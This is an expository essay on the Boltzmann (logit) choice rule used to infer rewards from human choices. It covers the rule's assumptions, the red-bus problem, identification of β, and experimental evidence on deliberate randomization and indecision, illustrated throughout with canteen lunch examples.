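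The Boltzmann rule assumes that choice probabilities depend on the options only through differences in reward. He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility* that several standard models of pairwise choice, including Luce's, ignore how differentiated the options are. Suppose a canteen sells soup with or without a bread roll at the same price, and the roll adds 0.1 to the reward. At β = 1, the rule predicts that 52.5% of choices will include the roll. But almost everyone would take it, because the comparison is so easy. If the choice were between soup and salad, with the same gap of 0.1, a near-even split would be quite believable.

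The odds between two options must ignore the rest of the menu, which is IIA again.

The rule assumes that one β applies to all questions, people and times. Suppose the canteen offers soup or salad on busy days, when the person's β is 0.5, and stew or a sandwich on quiet days, when it is 2. If the person values the better dish one unit more in both pairs, they choose it 62% of the time on busy days and 88% on quiet ones. An assistant that uses a single β will conclude that the difference in value between stew and a sandwich is four times as large as that between soup and salad. Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining several pieces of feedback allows a different β for each piece, but someone still has to supply those βs.

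The assistant multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, which is valid only if errors are independent over time. But people who face the same choice again soon afterwards tend to give the same answer. If the ten lunches in the earlier two-hypothesis example carried only as much information as five independent ones, the odds in favour of soup would fall from about 30 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

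Finally, the rule assumes that only reward pushes choices in a consistent direction. It allows for mistakes, but the better of two options is always the more likely choice. If the canteen's app lists salad first and, on a fifth of days, the person taps the top item without reading, soup's share drops from 0.70 to 0.56. The estimated advantage of soup then falls from 0.85 to 0.24, although the person likes soup as much as before.

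### Red buses, blue buses and robot arms

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to the third premise in 1960. In its popular version, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and the commuter doesn't care about the colour. IIA requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, and the two colours of bus are equally likely, so all three options must have a probability of one third. Repainting the buses would therefore cut the probability of driving from a half to a third. But the commuter would presumably still drive half the time and take each colour of bus a quarter of the time.

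The mistake carries over to reward inference. An assistant that observes those realistic shares sees the commuter choose the car twice as often as the red bus. At β = 1, it concludes that the car is better by ln 2, or about 0.69, although the commuter finds the two equally good.

The failure has a different explanation in each derivation. One assumes independent noise, but the two buses share the same noise. In the entropy argument, repainting turned two options into three, and a guess that spreads probability over options depends on how the observer counts them.

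Pitis gives a version in which a language model picks among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. The Boltzmann rule puts about 91% of the probability on the ten paraphrases combined and 9% on the one response that differs. He also cites a 2023 result by Xu and colleagues that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula misrank responses when one category contains many near-duplicates.

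A standard fix is the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978. The analyst groups similar options into nests, so the commuter in effect chooses between car and bus before choosing a bus colour. If the car and both buses are equally good, the odds of bus against car are 2^(μ/β), where β now applies within the nest and μ between nests. When μ equals β, the odds are 2 to 1, as under the Boltzmann rule. As μ/β goes to zero, the odds approach 1 to 1, which is what we wanted. But the analyst has to decide which options belong together, and a single menu provides little evidence for that decision.

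This is harder still for movements, because the possible paths form a continuum and most have close neighbours. Bobu and colleagues tested the problem on people recruited online. One group chose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long one to the right (a third, worse route served as an attention check), and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same routes plus two more on the right, similar to the original right-hand route. The Boltzmann rule predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

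The rule's prediction was clearly wrong, but the second group had only 37 people. About 15 of them went left, which is compatible with a true share from roughly 26% to 57%. That range excludes the predicted 23% but is too wide to show whether the extra routes had a small effect or none. People also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither the Boltzmann rule nor the paper's alternative predicted.

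That alternative, called LESS, divides the weight of each path by the density of similar paths around it, which also changes what a robot learns. When a person demonstrates a path with many near-copies, the copies are about as good as the original and add to the denominator in the Boltzmann rule. The rule then gives the demonstration a low probability even under the reward that explains it, so a robot using the rule learns too little from that path and too much from one with few neighbours.

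Correcting for similarity did not always make the estimates steadier. Twelve people guided a robot arm through household tasks, and Bobu and colleagues inferred their rewards repeatedly, using different random samples of alternative paths. With one demonstration at a time, the LESS estimates were steadier across samples than the Boltzmann estimates in two of three tasks. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann estimates were steadier. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the steadier estimates may not have been more accurate.

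### One number for caring and for care

The lunch record gave only the product of β and the difference in reward, not their separate values. More data of the same kind cannot help, because multiplying every reward by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves the probability of every choice from every menu unchanged. Adding a constant to all the rewards also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that the estimated reward becomes unique only once the analyst fixes the reward of some reference option. The usual solution for β is to set it to 1. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, does this and warns that "not identifiable" doesn't mean "not existing".

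Choices don't even show whether β is positive or negative. A person with β = 1 who prefers soup by 0.85 makes the same choices as a person with β = −1 who prefers salad by 0.85 and tends to pick what they like less. The data can't rule out the second description, so we reject it only because it's absurd.

If β is constant, the choices do identify the ratio between differences in value. Suppose someone chooses soup over salad 7 times in 10 and salad over stew 6 times in 10. The first difference is then about twice the second, whatever β is, and knowing this is enough to choose lunch for that one person.

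Choice frequencies alone aren't enough to compare how much two people care about something. A colleague who chooses soup over salad on 19 days out of 20 has log odds of 2.94, about three and a half times those of our original customer. She may care three and a half times as much about having soup, or she may choose more carefully. If an assistant orders one dish for both of them by adding up their estimated rewards, with β set to 1 for each, it will give more weight to whoever chooses more consistently.

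Prices could supply a common unit. If our customer becomes equally likely to take either dish when salad is 50p cheaper, then soup is worth 50p more to them than salad, and β is about 1.7 per pound. Comparing the two colleagues then requires assuming that 50p means as much to one as to the other.

### Why developers use it anyway

The rule is easy to work with because it gives an explicit formula for the probability of every choice, so software can compute how a small change in the estimated rewards would affect the fit to the data. According to Cundy and Filan, the rule can also be justified as optimal for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited amount of energy, set by β, for finding out which are good. Economists have a related account in which attention takes effort.

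The Boltzmann rule's other great advantage is that one formula covers many kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues apply it to spoken instructions, for example. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula captures this by comparing what the person said with what they could have said. It can even use the state of a room. If a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. The rule expresses each piece of evidence as the probability of a choice given a reward, so the robot can combine the evidence by multiplying these probabilities. In simulated grid worlds, the researchers found that demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons became more useful later.

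These are good reasons to choose a model when the alternative is to have none, but they don't make its premises true. Because the robot uses the same model to interpret instructions, corrections and carpets, one wrong assumption about how people choose affects how it interprets all three.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, grant that the rule is useful but argue that researchers should look for alternatives. They argue, among other things, that random utility models are an equally plausible account of noisy choice. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Boltzmann rule is itself a random utility model with Gumbel noise, though it is less flexible than random utility models in general.

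Their main argument is that human errors are systematic. People respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, anchor on irrelevant numbers and misjudge small and large probabilities. Many everyday decisions are also too complex for anyone to solve exactly, so people rely on shortcuts. No value of β describes such behaviour, because β sets how often the person errs but not in which direction. This seems right, and it directly challenges the sixth premise.

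The obvious remedy is to add the known biases to the model, but any list may omit an important one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described in 2018 a problem with learning the biases from the same choices as the rewards. Even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out that people systematically act against their own preferences, which is a more general form of the negative β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of people who make good use of limited time and computing power, so that theory constrains which errors to expect. These models need assumptions about how much time and computing power thinking takes. Those assumptions could also be wrong, but they concern something that experimenters can vary.

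Their deepest objection applies to every model that gives each option a single number. People act for reasons, and their values may not reduce to one scale. Our customer may choose salad because it is healthy and soup because it is comforting. An assistant that stores only an advantage of 0.85 for soup does not record these reasons, so if a doctor tells the customer to eat less salt, it cannot tell which dish the advice should count against.

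## Strength of preference or a wish to mix: two readings of inconsistent choices

If a customer always chooses soup over salad and salad over stew, an assistant can learn the order of the three dishes, but not whether the customer prefers soup to salad by a little or a lot. The assistant can learn more if the customer's choices vary, because the frequencies suggest whether the preference for soup over salad is stronger than the preference for salad over stew.

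This inference needs an empirical assumption, namely that people's errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. Economists call this a strength-of-preference effect. The Boltzmann rule builds it in through an exact formula, but a much weaker version will do. In 1958 Gérard Debreu, who also raised the red bus problem, defined a utility function that relies on no particular formula. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the definition, u must satisfy

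$$P(a, \{a,b\}) > P(c, \{c,d\}) \iff u(a) - u(b) > u(c) - u(d)$$

for any options a, b, c and d. The choice frequencies only have to put the gaps in the right order.

Some data have no such u. In the invented canteen table, salad and the sandwich are each chosen half the time when they are the only dishes, so they must have the same utility. Soup should then be chosen equally often against each, but it is chosen 70% of the time against salad and 65% against the sandwich. A random utility model fits that table perfectly, so shifting rankings alone don't guarantee that frequencies measure strength of preference. Noise with the same distribution for every pair does guarantee it, because such noise reverses a large difference in utility less often than a small one.

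### Errors and the size of the gap

In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets on poker dice and plotted how often each person accepted a bet against its estimated utility. The curves rose gradually, as the assumption requires. However, they picked which people's curves to show, and they had built the utilities from bets that people seemed indifferent about. The curves therefore had to pass through 50% where the difference in utility was zero.

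In a 2022 paper, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani showed how misleading this kind of circularity can be. They simulated 93 players who decided by coin toss whether to accept each of 170 bets, and fitted a standard random utility model to each player's choices. The choices formed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the fitted utilities, as if errors became rarer as the difference in utility grew. The curve disappeared when they estimated the utilities from half of the choices and plotted the other half.

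They applied the stricter method to 93 real players of a card game. The game used a red deck and a black deck, each with cards numbered 1 to 10. In each round, a player saw one red card and two black ones, then decided whether to pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would beat the red. If the red card was an 8 and the black cards were a 2 and a 4, only two of the eight remaining black cards could win, so a fair prize would be 40 cents. If the game offered 24 cents, refusing would be sensible for most people, though someone who enjoys risk could reasonably accept.

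About 27% of real choices went against the player's own estimated utilities. The share was close to half when betting and passing were nearly equal in utility, and close to zero when they were far apart. Differences in expected value, which ignore each person's attitude to risk, tracked the bets less well than differences in utility did.

So the relation between errors and gaps holds for gambles and isn't an artefact of the fitting. But it doesn't settle why people switch, because someone who mixed on purpose would also have little reason to do so when one option was clearly better.

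### A chooser who hedges

Under expected utility theory, a mixture of two options is never worth more than the better one, so a person who follows the theory never strictly prefers to toss a coin between them. Mark Machina proposed in 1985 that people might rank mixtures differently and prefer some mixture to either option alone. Their choices would then look random even though their preferences were fixed.

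Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella gave one account of such preferences in 2019. Agranov and Ortoleva describe it as follows. The person has a set W of utility functions for money, instead of just one. For each function v they work out the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that v counts as equally good. They then value the lottery p at the smallest of these amounts:

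$$V(p) = \min_{v \in W} v^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[v]\big)$$

Given two lotteries, they consider every possible mixture of the two and pick the one with the highest V.

An example shows why this leads to hedging. Someone feels that extra money matters half as much once they have enough, but can't decide whether "enough" is £10 or £20. They must choose between two bets. Bet A pays £20 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. Bet B pays £40 with probability 1/8 and otherwise £10.

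| | Sure equivalent if £10 is enough | Sure equivalent if £20 is enough | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | £12.50 | £15.00 | £12.50 |
| Bet B | £13.75 | £12.50 | £12.50 |
| A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 | £13.33 | £13.33 | £13.33 |

Bet A looks weak by one standard and B by the other. A mixture does acceptably by both, and the best mixture is worth 83p more than either bet alone. If an experimenter asks the question three times and pays out one of the answers at random, the ideal response is to choose A once and B twice.

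The person values the bets equally and wants the mixture, but an assistant that interprets those answers using the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will conclude that B is better by ln 2, or about 0.69.

If people's taste for randomizing takes the entropy form in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the frequencies of their choices still measure how much better one option is than another.

### Three repetitions in a row

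Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people mix on purpose. Nine in ten of their 80 students gave different answers to the same question when other questions came between the repetitions, but almost any theory can explain that. Agranov and Ortoleva then told the students about the repetition and had them answer seven of the ten questions again, three times in a row. The students were paid for one decision drawn at random from the two parts combined.

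Agranov and Ortoleva reasoned that a person's tastes shouldn't change from one screen to the next, and that someone who has just compared two lotteries has no obvious reason to compare them again. If so, neither changing tastes nor noisy evaluation should produce different answers when the same question is asked three times in a row. A person who wants a mixture of the two lotteries, however, will deliberately vary their answers.

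When the same question was repeated several times in a row, 71% of the students changed their answer at least once. They switched almost only on the four hard questions, and between 33% and 48% switched on each of these. In total, 61% of students switched in both parts of the experiment, but never when one lottery was better in every respect. Another 23% switched only when the repetitions were far apart, as the noise theories predict under these assumptions.

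Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who switched answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of these students, 41 said they had switched deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify, six said they had changed their minds, and one was indifferent. People can invent reasons after the fact, so this evidence deserves less weight than the choices themselves.

Finally, each question appeared once with the extra option of paying one token (five cents) to choose the lottery by coin flip. Twenty-nine percent of students bought the flip at least once.

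Carelessness over small stakes may not fully explain the switching. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology faced a single question three times in a row, with even odds of winning $45 on one of the lotteries, half of them switched. In similar short experiments, 34% of 47 students switched between two schedules of payments over time, and 42% of 57 switched between two ways of sharing money with strangers.

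The weak point is the assumption about consecutive screens. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model would also fit their data if it included a fresh shock each time a question was repeated, even immediately.

Their later overview adds evidence that doesn't rely on repetition. German university applicants had to submit several rankings at once, knowing that only one would count, and 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other without any strategic reason. In a laboratory experiment, people could choose a sure amount, a gamble that paid either $20 or nothing, or a mixture of the two. On average, they wanted a mixture for every sure amount between $5.30 and $12.

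In Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, about a third of participants randomized when deciding whether to share money with another person, but only 6% did so when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. The mug result is the most relevant to lunches, and it suggests that a wish to mix is less likely to explain inconsistent choices there.

### Mixed urns and costly coins

Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in utility couldn't explain the switching, because whether a question was labeled hard or easy predicted it much better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues began their reply with the original data, in which the lotteries in hard pairs differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens and those in easy pairs by at least 15. Agranov and Ortoleva had used a pilot study to choose the pairs, and had classed questions as hard if they split people evenly and took the longest to answer.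 Close values tend to cause both. The label was therefore largely another measure of the gap in value, and a regression that includes both can't reliably separate their effects.

In their first experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 103 students 37 pairs four times each. These included the seven pairs from Agranov and Ortoleva's consecutive repetitions, and most of the others had intermediate gaps in expected utility. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs. Students answered the 37 repeated pairs more consistently where the gap was wider, with a correlation of 0.71. When the researchers analysed only the seven borrowed pairs and added the hard/easy label, the estimated effect of the gap shrank by more than half, as we'd expect if the label had been hiding the gap's effect.

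For every pair, the students then chose one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and a ball drawn from the chosen urn decided which lottery they got. The five urns could therefore reproduce every frequency that four repeated choices could produce. If the students had switched because they wanted a mixture, the urns they picked should have resembled their earlier choices.

Students chose a mixed urn 945 times, and the urn's proportions matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those cases. An exact match is a demanding test, because the students hadn't known that each question would come up four times. But even if they had drawn every answer independently, using the probabilities of the urn they later chose, they would have matched about 40% of the time.

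In the counts that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues publish, 61% of the cases where a student chose a mixed urn involved a student who had earlier given the same answer all four times. Independent draws would produce four identical answers about 25% of the time. Of the 716 cases where a student had switched, 352, or about half, ended with the student turning down a free mixture and choosing an urn containing only one lottery.

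In the other half, people did take a mixed urn, compared with 19% of the cases without switching. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this link to people both switching and mixing more when two lotteries are close in utility. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that some of the switching was deliberate but badly executed.

Their second experiment tried to show the effect of closeness directly. The 225 participants, recruited online, saw each pair twice, once with a tax that halved every prize, which should bring the utilities closer together. They could always leave the decision to a free coin toss. The tax raised the share of coin tosses by a small but reliable amount, from 4.7% to 5.5%. The details fit the theory less well, because with the tax people tossed the coin more often in the easy pairs (8.7%) than in the hard ones (6.2%), although the easy pairs still had much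 wider gaps.

In the third experiment, 221 people chose from each of the seven borrowed pairs eight times, four times without a coin and four times with a coin that cost nothing, 10p, 30p or 50p to flip. They used the free coin 11.9% of the time and the paid ones 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never paid for a flip. But when no coin was on offer, they gave inconsistent answers in 32% of the combinations of a person and a pair.

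These figures are closer to the earlier coin result than they seem. If 165 of 221 people never paid, then 56 people, or 25%, paid at least once, compared with the 29% that Agranov and Ortoleva had found. One team counted the people who ever bought a flip and the other counted the flips, and the two results are compatible, since a sizeable minority will pay for randomness but seldom does. (The later participants had 21 chances to pay and the earlier ones had ten, so paying may still have been somewhat less common among the later group.) Charging for the coin is also a harsh test of whether people want a mixture, since they can get one free by tossing a coin in their head.

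The participants' explanations differed more. Only 31 people in the third experiment said they had noticed the repetitions and hadn't tried to be consistent. Ten described something like hedging, and twelve had changed their minds.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do report a result that fits poorly with their own position. When one lottery was slightly better in every respect, only 4 of 103 students ever switched, although the gap in utility was as small as in many hard pairs. Ordinary random utility models, which add noise to each option separately, predict far more errors there. The comparison was easy despite the small gap, as with the bread roll at no extra cost.

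### What the replications add

None of the three experiments in the reply repeated a question consecutively, so they don't test Agranov and Ortoleva's main finding, which other researchers have since reproduced. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, recorded mouse movements during the same kind of experiment and found that 84% of participants switched when repetitions were far apart and 65% when they came in a row. But when repetitions were far apart, 24% switched at least once on questions where one lottery was plainly better. Always choosing the better lottery beats any mixture of the two, so the hedging model can't explain those switches, and some people must have been making mistakes.

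In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave 109 students in Rome a new set of lotteries. When repetitions of a pair were far apart, 34% of choices on easy pairs and 38% on hard pairs differed from the student's first answer. When the repetitions came in a row, these figures fell to 20% and 27%. They treat the drop as the part of the inconsistency that inattention or forgetting could explain, and most of the rest as deliberate.

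The subtraction gives a reasonable upper limit on deliberate mixing. Repeating a choice consecutively removes the effects of memory and of time passing, but not the noise that arises each time a person looks at two options.

Manghi and colleagues also argue that the switching has little to do with how close the lotteries are. Their design tests this better than the original did, because the differences in expected value overlap between easy and hard pairs, and the two lotteries in one easy pair have the same expected value. But their results are mixed. In one analysis, the difference in expected value has no detectable effect on switching. In two others, which add a measure of whether the lotteries' attractions conflict, students switched less when the difference was larger, and the effect is clearly significant. They also measured closeness by expected value and not by each student's estimated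 utility, which tracked choices better in the card game. A weak effect of expected value is therefore poor evidence against the strength-of-preference explanation.

They found that students switched more when the attractions of two lotteries conflicted, for example when the one with the better chance of the top prize also had the higher chance of paying nothing. They interpret this as people occasionally trying for the big prize. They propose a formula for this pattern in which a person weighs up the attractions and becomes more likely to switch as the overall margin shrinks. Although the paper argues for deliberate mixing, this formula describes a strength-of-preference effect.

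The two camps largely agree about when people switch but disagree about why. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that gaps in utility predict switching in choices they did not use to estimate those utilities, and that switching between distant repetitions is a poor guide to the mixture a person picks when asked. Agranov and Ortoleva's study and its replications show that most students in these laboratories also vary their answers when they know the same question will be repeated immediately. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this as convincing evidence of a taste for randomizing when the opportunity is obvious, but add that announcing the repetitions may lead participants to think the experimenter expects variety.

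A canteen falls between the two designs. Lunches are a day apart, so tastes and attention have time to change, but customers know they will face the same choice tomorrow. They also eat every lunch, whereas these experiments usually paid participants for only one decision so that they wouldn't vary their answers to build up a balanced collection. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the laboratory evidence about the most ordinary reason for mixing lunches, which is getting tired of the same meal.

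It seems safest to treat switching between options as evidence that neither is strongly preferred to the other, and to be much more careful about inferring the strength of a preference from exactly how often each option is chosen.

### When everyone agrees

The cardinal reading is also limited when people's choices hardly vary. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a language model's answers. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Close to 100% of people would choose the improved response in each case, so the Bradley–Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

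More repetitions would hardly help. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, an option chosen 99% of the time is worth 4.6 units more than the alternative, and one chosen 99.9% of the time is worth 6.9 units more. To tell them apart, an observer has to count extremely rare errors. Even after 300 choices without an error, the observer could only just rule out a true rate of 99%. Whitfill and Slocum point out that, in practice, the data sets developers use typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses.

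How rarely people choose the wrong response might not measure how much the difference matters. People pick the correctly spelled response because the misspelling is easy to see, whether or not it matters much.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result about data that record only which response won. Suppose one language model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about style. Two developers could agree on which answer is better for each question but disagree about which model is better overall, because they weight the questions differently. Their recorded comparisons would be identical, so any training method that uses only those comparisons must select the same model for both, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

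Their remedy is to ask people directly how strong their preference is. They collected over 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one response with another. Labellers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing between the responses. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. That isn't a very demanding test, since the model trained on amounts had learned from the same kind of answer it was predicting.

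In a more convincing test, labellers compared two language models that differed on only three prompts, first one prompt at a time and then overall. The method that used stated payments matched the labeller's overall preference in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the method that used only choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment method was right 92% of the time and the choice method 33%.

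The gain was less uniform when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full chatbot on the real judgments. This chatbot produced the preferred response about as often as one trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better than the other chatbot when they weighted each case by what people said they would pay (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on matters of style. They wanted this trade-off, but the payments were hypothetical, and people may state amounts they wouldn't pay.

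At the canteen, a customer with a peanut allergy will always refuse the satay and will always take a fresh apple over a bruised one. An assistant that judges strength of preference by choice frequencies would protect the customer from bruised apples as carefully as from peanuts. Asking how much the customer would pay to avoid each would reveal the difference.

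## Indifference, indecision and trying things out

A customer who orders soup half the time and salad the other half may like the two dishes equally, may be unable to rank them, or may still be trying things out. The Boltzmann rule gives the dishes equal rewards in all three cases. Ok and Tserenjigmid define each motive so that an observer can check it against choice probabilities. In each definition the person has one fixed ranking, but the definitions differ in how strictly that ranking limits the person's choices.

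### Three motives and how to test for them

Choices are "induced by indifference" if some complete ranking, which compares every pair of options and may contain ties, satisfies

$$P(x, S) > 0 \iff x \text{ is among the best options in } S$$

for every menu S. Suppose a customer splits evenly between soup and salad, always takes either of them over a sandwich, and never takes the sandwich when all three are on offer. This fits the definition, with soup and salad tied for first place.

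Now suppose the customer takes soup 99% of the time and salad 1%, whether or not a sandwich is available, and never takes the sandwich. This also meets the definition, which depends only on which probabilities are zero, but it hardly looks like indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that such a person prefers soup, and that the rare exceptions come from mistakes or changing moods.

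In their next example, the person has no complete ranking of the options. In canteen terms, the menu has soup, a plain salad, and the same salad with a free bread roll. The customer splits evenly between soup and either salad, but always picks the salad with the roll over the plain one. If the even splits were ties, both salads would be as good as soup and therefore as good as each other, but the customer prefers the one with the roll. It makes more sense to suppose that the customer can't rank soup against either salad but is sure that a free roll is an improvement.

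To cover such cases, Ok and Tserenjigmid allow some pairs of options to be unranked. Choices are "induced by lack of strict preference" if the person sometimes chooses each option that nothing on the menu strictly beats, and never chooses any other. Two options count as equally good only if they compare the same way with every other option. The salad with the roll is strictly better than the plain salad but not better than the soup, so the customer is indecisive between soup and the plain salad rather than indifferent.

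Under either definition, if a person sometimes picks a dish from a long menu, they must also sometimes pick it from any shorter menu that includes it. The definitions differ on when the person must sometimes pick a dish from the long menu. Under indifference, it's enough that they sometimes choose it over one of the dishes they pick from that menu, when offered just the two. Under indecision, meaning a lack of strict preference, they must sometimes choose it over each of those dishes in such a pairing. The person sometimes chooses the plain salad over soup but never over the salad with the roll, so never picking it from the full menu contradicts indifference but not indecision.

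Trying things out needs more than zeros. Choices are "compatible with experimentation" if there is a complete ranking such that:

- the options chosen most often from any menu are among the best on it;
- the person never chooses a better option less often than a worse one;
- an option ranks higher than another if the person chooses it more often from every menu that has both, leaving aside menus from which they never choose the other.

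Someone who chooses their favourite dish on 90% of days and their second favourite on the rest fits this definition. With three dishes, they don't fit the other two definitions, because they sometimes choose their least favourite when either of the others is the only alternative, but never when both are available.

Ok and Tserenjigmid describe all of these tests as necessary but not sufficient. Any rule that gives every option some chance is induced by indifference, since we can declare all the options tied. Real data make the problem worse, because even if someone chooses the salad with the roll ten times out of ten, the true probability of that choice could be only 75%. An observer therefore can't be sure that the probability of choosing the other option is zero. And if we count a single slip of the finger as a real choice, an option the person never meant to choose seems to be one they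 sometimes choose, which can erase the evidence of a strict preference.

### Which dish is better for the customer?

If we know the motive, we can use the matching ranking to judge what is good for the person. Under indifference, one dish is better than another only if the person always chooses it when those two are on offer. Otherwise, the two are equal. Under lack of strict preference, "better" means the same thing, but some of the remaining pairs are unranked instead of equal. Under experimentation, the better dish is the one the person chooses more than half the time when those two are on offer. This holds in all the models that Ok and Tserenjigmid study and find compatible with experimentation.

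These rankings can disagree about the same customer. In the invented canteen table with soup, salad and sandwiches, the customer sometimes chooses each dish over each of the others. The indifference reading ranks all three equally. So does the indecision reading, because no comparison is one-sided enough to distinguish a difference in value from a tie. The experimentation reading ranks soup first and the other two equal second.

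Luce's model, and therefore the Boltzmann rule, always fits both interpretations. Because it gives every option a positive probability, it passes the indifference test with every option tied, however large the differences in reward. It is also compatible with experimentation, in which case the options rank in order of reward. A developer who treats estimated rewards as the customer's welfare is in effect assuming experimentation, though the choices don't require that assumption.

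In additive random utility models, each option has a fixed value plus noise, and some choice probabilities can be zero if the noise is bounded. Ok and Tserenjigmid give three options the values 1, 2 and 3 and add independent noise of either −0.7 or 0.7 to each. The option worth 1 can beat the option worth 2, by 1.7 to 1.3, but it can never beat the option worth 3, whose lowest total is 2.3. The choices therefore aren't induced by indifference, but they are induced by lack of strict preference. The latter is true of every additive model the paper considers, in which all options have the same finite list of possible errors and any combination of errors can occur.

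The ranking behind them has a threshold δ, equal to the largest possible error minus the smallest, which is 1.4 here. One option is strictly better than another only if its value is higher by more than δ. If the errors are also independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the model is compatible with experimentation too. In that case, the ranking follows the values, with no threshold.

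Not every random utility model fits the indecision definition. Suppose someone ranks salad first, soup second and a sandwich last on some days, and reverses this order on the others. This person sometimes picks soup when it is offered with either of the other dishes alone, but never when all three are available. An assistant that saw only choices from the full menu might conclude that soup was the worst dish, although the person never ranks it last.

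### Adding a small bonus

The bread roll example suggests a practical way to tell indecision from a tie: add a small bonus to one of two options that someone chooses about equally often. If the two were exactly tied, the person should now consistently choose the one with the bonus. If the person can't rank them, they should still choose each about equally often, even though they would always take the bonus if it were the only difference.

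A noisy near-tie can produce the same pattern. Suppose soup and salad are equally good on average, with errors of −0.7 or 0.7 on each, and the canteen improves the salad by 0.5. Soup still wins on the quarter of days when its error is positive and the salad's is negative. The customer always takes the improved salad over the ordinary one, provided that their mood affects both salads equally. So, like the undecided customer, they sometimes choose soup over either salad but never the ordinary salad over the improved one. Soup stops winning only when the improvement reaches 1.4.

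What separates the two explanations is how large a bonus the split survives, compared with how noisy the person's other choices are. Suppose an assistant has learned from other dishes that β is about 1.7 per pound for this customer. If soup and salad are tied, the Boltzmann rule predicts the following:

| Discount on salad | Predicted share of salad |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 5p | 52% |
| £1 | 85% |
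| £2 | 97% |

A 5p discount is useless as a test, because detecting the shift reliably would take about 4,000 lunches. A £2 discount is a good test because if the customer still took soup on four days out of ten, ordinary noise would be a poor explanation. It would produce that many soups only about once in 5,000 tries.

That result wouldn't prove indecision, because the comparison between soup and salad might be much noisier than the ones used to estimate β. A person who deliberately mixes two dishes could also go on mixing after one got cheaper. The bonus is large enough to rule out noise of the estimated size, but this depends on the estimate being accurate.

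### Experiments with people who can't decide

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran what amounts to a small-improvement test in 21 steps. Participants chose between two urns, each holding 100 balls, each red or black, and won €15 if a ball of their colour came out. One urn had an unknown mixture. The other had a known mixture that changed by five balls from one step to the next, which changed its average payout by 75 cents. At each step, participants could also say they were indifferent and let a random device choose.

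Someone who can put a single value on the unknown urn should be indifferent in at most one row. Yet 48% of participants chose the indifference option more than once, and over a third chose it at least three times. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, only 10% chose it more than once. If people chose indifference just because the two options were close in value, they should have done so as often with the sure payment.

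This is decent evidence against small random errors, though the unknown urn may also be harder to value and so produce larger errors. The groups were also small, with 35 and 40 people left after Cettolin and Riedl excluded those who had made plainly inferior choices. In a further experiment, they raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20. People then tended to use the indifference option in rows where the known urn had better odds, as expected if they hold a range of beliefs about the unknown urn's odds.

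People might also have let the device choose because they liked a mixture. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used a new task that measured how much people would pay to mix. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, explain that the task relies on the assumption that someone with complete preferences who chooses to mix should be willing to pay something for it. About half of the participants had made choices that clashed with standard models of complete preferences. Of these, roughly half behaved as if they couldn't rank the options and a third as if they wanted to randomize, while the rest showed signs of both.

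Because the device was free, some undecided people may have tossed a coin in their heads and reported the result as a choice. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*. Their experiment charged people ¥0.10 to choose for themselves and nothing to let a computer choose at random. Most people left at least some decisions to the computer. Agranov and Ortoleva, who charged for a coin flip instead, had found that most students never bought one. Both results make sense if many people don't mind which option they get when the options are close, but don't particularly want a lottery.

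Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 online participants compare pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say that they didn't know. An algorithm ignored the "don't know" responses, estimated each person's preferences from the other answers, and later used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. This gave participants a reason to rank the gambles when they had a view and to say they didn't know when they had none.

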